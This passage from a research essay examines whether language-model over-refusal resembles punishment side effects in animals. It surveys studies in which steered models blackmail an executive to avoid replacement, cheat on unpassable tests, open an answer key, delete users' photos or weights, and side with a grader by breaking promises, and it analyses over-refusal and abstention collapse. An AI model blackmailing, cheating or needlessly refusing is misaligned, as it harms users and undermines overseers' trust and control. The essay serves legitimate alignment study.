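Fine-tuning reduced both frustration and rule-breaking. The researchers trained Gemma to imitate 6,000 of its own correct math solutions, rewritten in a calm tone, along with 1,500 examples of finding and fixing a mistake. This cut the rise in frustration under rejection by 1.78 points. A neutral tone worked about as well. To check that the trained models weren't just writing more calmly, the researchers gave them and the original model identical conversations. After seven rejections, the model trained on the neutral tone misbehaved 48% of the time, compared with 65% for the original.

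Most of that improvement had little to do with rejection, since the trained models also misbehaved less after neutral conversations. Only two other kinds of training clearly reduced the extra misbehavior that rejection caused. One gave the model a joyful personality, and the other used invented documents that presented failure as a normal part of long efforts. Both made the model worse at correcting errors; the joyful model caught 25% of planted mistakes, down from 41%.

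### Emotion vectors in Claude

A group at Anthropic looked for representations of emotion inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, chose 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each. In every story a character felt the emotion, but the text never named it. The researchers recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text, and averaged them over the stories for each emotion. The vector for an emotion e is

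v(e) = average activation for stories about e − average activation across all emotions

They then removed directions along which the activations also varied in emotionally neutral conversations.

The vectors respond to the meaning of a text, not just its emotional words. In one prompt, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams made the "terrified" vector more active, although the rest of the cheerful prompt was unchanged.

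Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect behavior by adding them to the model's activations as it wrote, a technique called steering. In one scenario, Claude learns from company emails that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. Adding the "desperate" vector, at 5% of the size of a typical activation, raised the rate to 72%, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it to zero.

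Desperation had a similar effect on programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. Claude cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers subtracted the "desperate" vector and about 70% of the time when they added it. In one example, a steered model cheated without any sign of emotion in its text. A distress-like state may therefore affect a model even when its wording is calm.

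These states persist differently from an animal's fear. The vectors mostly represent whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and the same vectors represent the emotions of the user, the assistant and characters in a story. Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign of a lasting mood in the model's activity, although the model can reactivate the same emotion by attending to earlier text.

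Sofroniew and colleagues also compared the finished model with its base version. Training had made the vectors for brooding, reflective, vulnerable, gloomy and sad more active just before a reply, and those for playful, exuberant and enthusiastic less active. The vectors for spiteful and obstinate also became less active, which weakens the parallel with a punished animal. The researchers suggest that the training discouraged both flattery and defensiveness. The shift was much the same on neutral and upsetting prompts, which suggests a general change of tone. The comparison covers everything that happened after pretraining, so it can't isolate the effect of penalties.

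### Injected pain

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, used a similar method to look for pain in 25 open-weight models. They compared sentences about physical, emotional, social, moral and mental pain with sentences about fear, anger, bad news, harmless sensations and neutral events. Every model, including base models that had never been trained as assistants, had a direction in its activations that separated the pain sentences from the others.

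Tagliabue and colleagues added the pain direction to the activations of Qwen2.5 models and offered them a choice of two buttons. Steered models that had also been fine-tuned pressed buttons that deleted the user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% without steering. They did this even when pressing the button brought no benefit. A fear vector of the same size led to far fewer harmful choices. The researchers conclude that the pain direction disrupts the model's avoidance of harm more than it makes the model seek relief.

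*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether models can tell when this direction is active. Three models from the Llama and Qwen families worked on neutral tasks with the pain direction injected into their activations, then answered questions about whether anything had changed. They almost never named pain more often than their own altered text could explain. Qwen2.5-32B never named it in 2,880 trials with an injected direction. Keeping the injection on during the question made little difference. At about the strength used in the original work, no model named pain more than 1.9% of the time.

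A simple classifier could nevertheless distinguish pain from sadness in the models' activations with at least 98% accuracy, and models that Ferrara trained to report the state did so perfectly on new tasks. The injected pain also affected choices. Given a choice between a button that deleted the user's photos and one that turned on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photos in 80% to 83% of trials with pain, compared with 16% to 29% of trials with sadness.

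Some of the effect on choices in such experiments reflects the order of the options rather than something like pain. In a version where the photo button was described as bringing relief and the other button did nothing, Qwen2.5-32B chose to delete the photos 92% of the time when that button came first and 16% of the time when it came second. Ferrara concludes that much of the steering effect in this version was a shift toward the first option.

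These results count against treating a model's words as reports of its state. If models don't mention a strong injected state, Gemma's apologies may not report a state either. But the results don't rule out such a state, because a state can affect behavior without being felt or reported. Behavior analysts infer fear in rats from freezing and from the drop in pressing, and the same kind of evidence could support calling a model's state a functional analogue of fear. However, that evidence has to include the effects that over-refusal would require, and most of the effects found so far are different.

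### Fear and refusal

None of these experiments tested whether a fear-like vector makes a model hedge or refuse harmless requests. One could test this directly by subtracting the "afraid" vector while a model processes harmless prompts it usually refuses, and counting how many it still refuses.

The closest results are mixed. When Sofroniew and colleagues added the "afraid" vector to Claude in conversations with users who held implausible beliefs, its replies became harsher, which is almost the opposite of hedging. Subtracting the "nervous" vector made Claude more likely to blackmail and led it to express less concern about whether doing so was right. Something like nervousness may support restraint, but refusing to blackmail someone is justified caution rather than over-refusal. Sofroniew and colleagues also mention that Zou and colleagues had earlier changed a model's refusal rates by steering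 it with emotion representations.

During Claude's training, the "angry" vector was active in some refusals of harmful requests. The "unsettled" and "paranoid" vectors were active when the model kept rechecking an answer it had already worked out, which seems similar to hedging. The researchers observed only an association, since they did not change the vectors to see whether the checking stopped.

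Ferrara compared the pain direction with the difference between models' activations on requests that assistants usually decline and on harmless ones. The two hardly overlapped, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Anger had the highest similarity of any emotion, at 0.17. Ferrara did not have the models answer the requests, so these results are evidence about the geometry of their activations, not about refusals.

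More often, distress-like states made models less restrained. Desperation led to blackmail and cheating, injected pain led to deleted photos, and repeated rejection led Gemma to open the answer key. Frightened rats become less active, whereas these models did more of what they were supposed to avoid. If the same states are active when a model reads a harmless chemistry question, they could make it answer carelessly as easily as refuse.

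### Hostile replies

Hostile replies to criticism are the most obvious possible counterpart to aggression in animals. They appear to be uncommon, although none of these studies counted them separately. Soligo and colleagues' scale includes angry language, so the figure of less than 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families is also an upper limit on how often those models' replies were strongly and openly angry after seven rejections. Cold or sarcastic replies could still have scored low.

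Gemma's replies sounded distressed far more often, but they mostly expressed self-blame. The most distressed replies were full of words such as "struggling", "failures" and "myself". In a separate test, one model sent other models dismissals and threats meant to upset them, and Gemma scored highest on fear, depression and frustration, but not on anger.

A few replies were sharper. Grok 4.1, from xAI, accused a user of trying to trick it and told the user to drop the pretense. Gemini 2.5 Flash said it would no longer respond to messages such as "Wrong". Both replies resemble countercontrol more than the fighting of shocked rats, because the models resisted the person criticizing them.

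Models can act aggressively. When steered strongly with the "angry" vector, Claude exposed an executive's affair to the whole company, giving up any chance to use it for blackmail. But ordinary criticism rarely seems to make models aggressive. When a user told unsteered Claude that its last answer was a waste of time, it agreed that the user was right to complain.

### Imitation of human text

A simpler explanation is that models write about failure and criticism the way people do. Their training text contains many apologies, confessions of incompetence and angry exchanges, and a model that predicts text well has to predict how someone sounds after seven rejections. This explanation fits the base models' occasional distress and Claude's use of the same emotion vectors for itself as for fictional characters.

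Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) show that training a model to imitate examples can make it act distressed even when the examples don't seem to contain distress (*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*). They searched automatically for sets of about 150 ordinary-looking questions and answers that change a model's behavior unexpectedly. They found 1,279 sets that made a small Qwen model act distressed more often, and hundreds that made it threaten users. One set contained only everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the model trained on it responded to criticism with repetitive apologies.

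No one scored or penalized the model's answers when training it on these sets, so neither distress nor hostility is a sign that a model was penalized. But the search was for sets with these effects, so it doesn't show how often normal training data has them. Ye and colleagues note that the effects were often modest and that some did not reappear when they repeated the training.

Imitation explains the origin of distress-like behavior better than its effects. An actor who learned to play a desperate man from novels might still make desperate choices in the role, and Claude's "desperate" vector changes Claude's choices wherever the vector came from. The objection that the behavior is imitation is stronger for visible signs of distress, since a model can learn to produce or suppress those without much else changing.

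Jhaveri and colleagues propose judging a model's supposed state by its effects. They are answering Xiao and colleagues, who argue that measurements of AI welfare are empty because developers can train a model to show any sign they like. Under this test, if training removes one sign and leaves the model's other behavior unchanged, there was no such state. If the signs, internal activity and behavior all change together, the training has changed a real state, whether or not the model feels it. They report that Gemma's frustration only partly passes, because the indicators disagree and the effect doesn't extend to the arithmetic task.

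### What criticism leaves out

The rejection experiments criticized models within conversations, so they provide no direct evidence about the lasting effects of training penalties. A model that became strongly distressed under criticism could have gone through millions of penalties in training without any of them causing lasting distress. Training could also make a model over-refuse even if it stays calm when criticized.

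Comparisons between base and finished models come closer to testing whether penalties cause distress-like behavior, but the results don't suggest that they do. Training after pretraining increased this behavior in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen and OLMo, so if penalties were part of that training for all three, they don't reliably increase it. When Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma against distressed replies, its replies became calmer.

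An experiment by Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, which Jhaveri and colleagues describe, may be the best reason to keep the question open. Reinforcement learning on a maze with no emotional content strengthened the model's use of an existing internal direction that seems to represent how well things are going for it. Steering along that direction changed the model's confidence, how often it backtracked and how often it refused harmless prompts together. This connects reinforcement learning to a welfare-like state, and that state to over-refusal. But the change in refusals came from steering, so it is still unknown whether penalties in ordinary training push a model far enough along the same direction to make it refuse more.

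## Whether over-refusal is a side effect of punishment or only resembles one

Researchers who study human disorders in animals face a similar problem, because a rat can act like a depressed person for different reasons. In 1984 the psychologist Paul Willner proposed three standards for animal models of depression, which van den Berg (2022) explains in *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder*. Face validity means that the symptoms look alike. Predictive validity means that treatments which help patients also help the animal, and useless ones don't. Construct validity means that the same explanation, including the same kind of cause, fits both. Belzung and Lemoine argued in *Criteria of validity for animal models of psychiatric disorders* (2011) that the causes can differ physically but must mean something similar to the animal and the patient.

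Van den Berg applies the standards to learned helplessness. In the original experiments, dogs that had received inescapable shocks later failed to escape escapable ones. Helpless animals resemble depressed patients in many ways, and several kinds of antidepressant reverse the animals' passivity. But learned helplessness is also associated with other psychiatric disorders, so the resemblance isn't specific to depression. *Evaluating the Validity of Model Organisms* adds that researchers accept some rodent tests of depression mainly because antidepressants change the rodents' behavior, even though people don't show that behavior.

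Over-refusal resembles a side effect of punishment fairly closely in its symptoms and treatment. Refusal in models and suppression in pigeons both weaken as the situation becomes less like the original one, and experience with harmless cases narrows both. The resemblance is weaker in cause, because imitation alone can produce over-refusal. In one comparison in *C-ΔΘ* (2026), researchers trained six models on about 700 refusals of harmful prompts in each of five categories, with no helpful examples. Across the 30 combinations of model and category, the models refused between 19% and 99% of harmless prompts. Over-refusal is therefore not specific to penalties, just as helplessness is not specific to depression.

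### Why resemblance proves less in a language model

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, adapt Willner's standards to AI. They argue that similar symptoms are weak evidence in a language model, because its training text describes those symptoms. Their main example is a study in which GPT-4 scored as highly anxious on a clinical questionnaire after reading about traumatic events, and as less anxious after a relaxation text. They asked models from three other developers what a person would score after reading the same texts, and all three predicted the rise and the fall. GPT-4 may therefore have only continued the text the way a person would have written it.

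One proposed test of whether a model's history changed it is to compare the model with an identical copy that lacks the history. Another comparison uses a "told copy", which is given the training examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. If the told copy behaves like the trained one, having the examples in the prompt was enough to produce the behavior. Kim and Kim ran something close to this when they put a few stock refusals into a base model's prompt, and the model over-refused.

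Finally, an experiment has to distinguish between rival explanations. For decades psychologists thought that helpless animals had learned that nothing they did mattered. Another possible explanation is that animals become passive by default under prolonged shock, and learn to overcome this only if they can end the shocks. Both explanations fit the animals' behavior. In 2005 Amat and colleagues silenced a region of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats were ending shocks by turning a wheel. The rats still learned to use the wheel, but a day later they were as passive as rats that had never had control, which only the second explanation predicts.

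Schulz and Scheuber examined 43 studies of psychiatric or similar states in machines. None of the studies of text-trained models tested whether the model was only extrapolating from text. Three studies compared rival theories, but none did so conclusively.

### Learned incapacity

*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) uses learned helplessness as an analogy for a pattern of refusals it calls "learned incapacity." In a single conversation of 86 turns, a chatbot readily analyzed outside companies and even fictional organizations, but repeatedly declined to analyze its own developer or the developer's policies, replying that the function was unavailable or that it would need internal documents. When it refused, it also tended to remark on its own role and limits.

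The conversation shows that a chatbot can refuse a task on one subject but perform it on others, which is a form of topic avoidance. The cause can't be determined from the conversation. The developer might have trained the model on example refusals, penalized certain answers or written instructions into the prompt. The chatbot may also have been right that it lacked the documents, and its early refusals may have encouraged later ones. Lee makes no claim about causes, or about other users and models.

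Lee does offer a formula for the tendency to refuse,

1 / (1 + e^(−β(A − C)))

where A is the pressure from safety training and company policy, C is the model's competence at the task and β is how sharply refusal responds to the difference. But Lee infers A and C from the conversation, including the model's replies. If refusals are the evidence that the pressure was high, the pressure can't also explain the refusals.

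The analogy with learned helplessness is also wrong about the cause. The dogs became helpless because the shocks came whatever they did, whereas a model's scores depend on its answers. If penalties did cause these refusals, the closer comparison is with a rat punished for pressing one lever.

Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, reproduced the cause of helplessness more faithfully. Pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B played a button game. One copy's rewards depended on its answers, and its partner received the same rewards whatever it answered. Both copies then learned a new task. The copies with control improved more in all eight pairs, by an average of 4 percentage points of expected reward. Copies that had received no rewards learned about as fast as those with uncontrollable ones, so the difference came mostly from the benefit of control,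 with little harm from lacking it. In a second experiment, both copies trained on identical answers with the same number of rewards, and the copy whose rewards followed its answers still learned faster. The model was very small and the experiments used rewards, not shocks, but the results don't support the idea that models learn to give up.

### The case for a functional analogue

Behavior analysts define punishment by its effect on behavior, so someone defending the comparison doesn't need to show that a model feels fear. If penalties for harmful answers make a model help less with harmless requests, the model shows generalized suppression in the same sense as a rat that is punished for pressing one lever and then presses a second lever less.

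Learning that spreads to similar cases could also explain both the pigeons' pecking and the models' refusals without appealing to emotion. But over-refusal is a side effect of punishment only if the penalties caused it, so refusals that a model copied from examples don't count, however similar they look.

### The case that only the word is shared

A skeptic can reply that people pick the symptoms that match. Someone who expects a penalized model to act like a punished animal will count needless refusals as suppression, apologies as fear and rude replies as aggression. With this many behaviors to choose from, some would match by chance. Mismatches get less attention, such as the distress-like states that made models cheat more instead of doing less. Behavior analysts also dispute how common the side effects are in animals.

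The word "punishment" also covers very different operations, from a shock that a rat feels to a below-average score in GRPO. If every below-average score counts as punishment, almost all training with GRPO or similar methods involves it. "Side effect of punishment" then means little more than "side effect of training", and developers could not avoid the effect by replacing penalties with rewards.

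This is the more serious objection, because researchers can deal with selective matching by making predictions in advance.

### Siding with the grader

Animals are said to avoid a punisher. If a model came to treat its grader the same way, further training should make it less inclined to do what the grader wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in OpenAI's o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

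Researchers took versions of o3 from four points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents about what different parties prefer. For example, one copy's documents said that the grader liked double quotation marks in code and users liked single ones, while another copy's documents said the reverse. If the model follows the grader, the two copies will use different quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When the grader was not one of the parties, the models' preferences changed much less during training, though the trend varied between tests.

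The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. When the documents described leaders who wanted honesty and a grader that rewarded finished tasks, the late version broke its promise 87% of the time. When the documents reversed these preferences, it did so 9% of the time. The figures for an early version were 40% and 24%.

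Training thus drew the model toward the grader. Siding with a punisher could also be a way to avoid punishment, as when a child obeys a strict teacher, but if the analogy fits both siding with the grader and keeping away from it, neither behavior is evidence for the analogy. The grader also gives high scores, and the study did not separate their effects from those of low scores.

The children Lovaas and Simmons treated are a closer parallel. They stopped injuring themselves only in the places and around the people they associated with shock. Their behavior, too, depended on who delivered the consequences. Animals also learn such distinctions from rewards, so this similarity isn't specific to punishment.

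### Four tests and their predictions

The table lists the predictions of the three views, which differ most for helpful answers that would still have scored well. Penalties should reduce these answers too only if over-refusal is a functional analogue of generalized suppression, because the reduction would then carry over from similar, penalized answers.

| Test | Shared name only | Unequal costs | Functional analogue |
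|---|---|---|---|
| Train matched copies by penalty and by imitation | Penalties add no over-refusal | Penalties add some only if needless refusals cost little | Penalties add some even if needless refusals cost a lot |
| Penalize one behavior and reward another in the same model | The rewarded behavior continues | It continues if the model can tell the two apart | It falls too, at least at first |
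| Raise the penalty but keep the cost of refusing fixed | Over-refusal stays the same | Refusals increase only where helping no longer pays | Refusals also increase where helping still pays |
| Compare refusals with similarity to the penalized prompts | The pattern is the same as after imitation | Refusals follow the probability of harm | Refusals follow similarity, and go further only if something like fear is at work |

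### Penalties compared with imitation

No one appears to have run a fully matched comparison of training by imitation and training by reinforcement learning. Xue and colleagues came closest, by training copies of the same altered Llama-3 model on the same harmful prompts with each method. With Alpaca as the helpful data, both copies refused nearly all of OR-Bench's hard prompts. On other harmless prompts, the copy trained by imitation refused more. It refused 57% of a set of everyday questions and 96% of a set of harmless counterparts to harmful requests, while the copy trained by reinforcement learning refused 7% and 67%.

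These results are evidence against the idea that penalties make a model over-refuse more than imitation does. But the copy trained by reinforcement learning was also less safe, failing to refuse 8% of one set of harmful prompts, compared with 1% for the other copy. When the helpful examples came from the harmful prompts themselves, the figures were 25% and 8%. A copy that refuses less in general will also refuse fewer harmless requests, so a fair test would compare the copies at the same rate of harmful answers.

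### Penalized and rewarded answers in one model

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, ran something like the two-lever test with questions in place of levers. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of factual questions that it usually got right and ones that it usually got wrong. Right answers earned a point, wrong answers lost points and abstaining scored 0. They chose the mixture so that answering every question would lose points on average.

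Within ten updates, the model's median probability of answering an easy question also fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. It could still answer correctly, getting 94% to 97% of the easy questions right when the researchers forced it to respond. In matched runs where they removed the scores for the hard questions from the updates, the median stayed at 1.000. The scores for the hard questions had therefore suppressed answers to the easy ones, which is generalized suppression by the functional definition. Unequal penalties can't explain it, since answering the easy questions was still rewarded.

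Che and colleagues explain the collapse without emotion. A shared tendency to answer governs both kinds of question, so penalties on one reduce answers to the other. If p is the probability of answering, the effect of the scores on this tendency is proportional to

p(1 − p)

Developers often add a term that pulls the model back toward its original behavior, but here that pull is multiplied by the same factor. The factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.008 when p is 0.008. Once the model has nearly stopped answering, neither the points it could earn nor the pull toward its old behavior has much effect. In a single run, a larger model started answering again, but only after more than 6,000 updates.

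The setup was artificial because the model's first word had to signal whether it would answer or refuse. No one seems to have repeated the test with harmful and harmless requests, but the original result is the best evidence so far that penalties can suppress an unpenalized behavior in a language model.

### Larger penalties at the same cost of refusing

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school math problems, giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know" and varying the penalty for a wrong answer. Before training, 70% of the model's answers were right. At that accuracy, answering scores the same on average as saying "I don't know" when the penalty is 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3 points. At a penalty of about 3, the model kept answering, probably because its accuracy improved during training. At about 9, it ended up answering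 at most 3% of new problems.

With a penalty of 9, answering still scores better on average than abstaining if the model is more than 90% sure. A model that solves 70% of such problems can presumably solve some of them with more than 90% reliability, so the scoring rule alone probably doesn't explain why it abstained on nearly all of them. The same doubt applies to Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle model, which abstained on everything at a penalty of 20.

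This test works only if the training method preserves the size of the penalty. Che and colleagues show that GRPO's usual scaling removes that size information once the model answers so rarely that a group seldom contains more than one answer.

Other researchers have varied the score for abstaining instead. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), needless abstentions rose substantially when they weren't penalized. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a model with 2 billion weights never abstained when "I don't know" scored −0.5 and always did when it scored 0.3. The score clearly affects how often models abstain, even if it doesn't explain everything. None of these experiments varied the penalty for harmful help, so they leave the question open for over-refusal itself.

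### Spread beyond similarity

A frightened rat stops pressing even a lever that has never produced a shock. If penalties put a model in a similar state, it should refuse requests unrelated to the penalized ones. Without such a state, refusal should spread only to requests similar to the penalized ones. Researchers would have to measure that similarity in the model's gradients, because requests that look unrelated to people can depend on the same weights.

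Bottman and Oblomkov made this kind of prediction for two small models that judged whether programs were correct or buggy. Answering "correct" always earned a fixed score. Answering "buggy" earned a different score, and only if the model also gave an input that exposed the bug. They calculated from gradients measured before training that the models would start calling correct programs buggy once reporting a real bug earned, on average, about 2.2 times the fixed score.

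At a ratio of 2, both models eventually recognized correct programs about as often as before. At a ratio of 3, the share they recognized fell within 40 updates from 80% to 13% in one model and from 74% to 30% in the other, then recovered to about half. Similarity had predicted roughly where the spread would begin, though the researchers ran each model only once at each ratio. The answer that spread was a rewarded one, so this kind of carryover is not unique to penalties.

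The evidence on refusals is more limited. After reinforcement learning, Xue and colleagues' model refused nearly all the lookalike prompts but only 2% of database questions. Refusal seems to have spread to similar prompts rather than increased across the board. However, the training included a term that kept the model close to its original behavior, which may have prevented refusals on unrelated questions.

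A direct test would measure how similar thousands of harmless prompts are to the penalized ones, use that similarity to predict which prompts the model refuses, and count the refusals it fails to predict. If a model refused many unrelated prompts after penalties, but not after equally effective training by imitation, something like the suppression of behavior in frightened animals would become a serious explanation.
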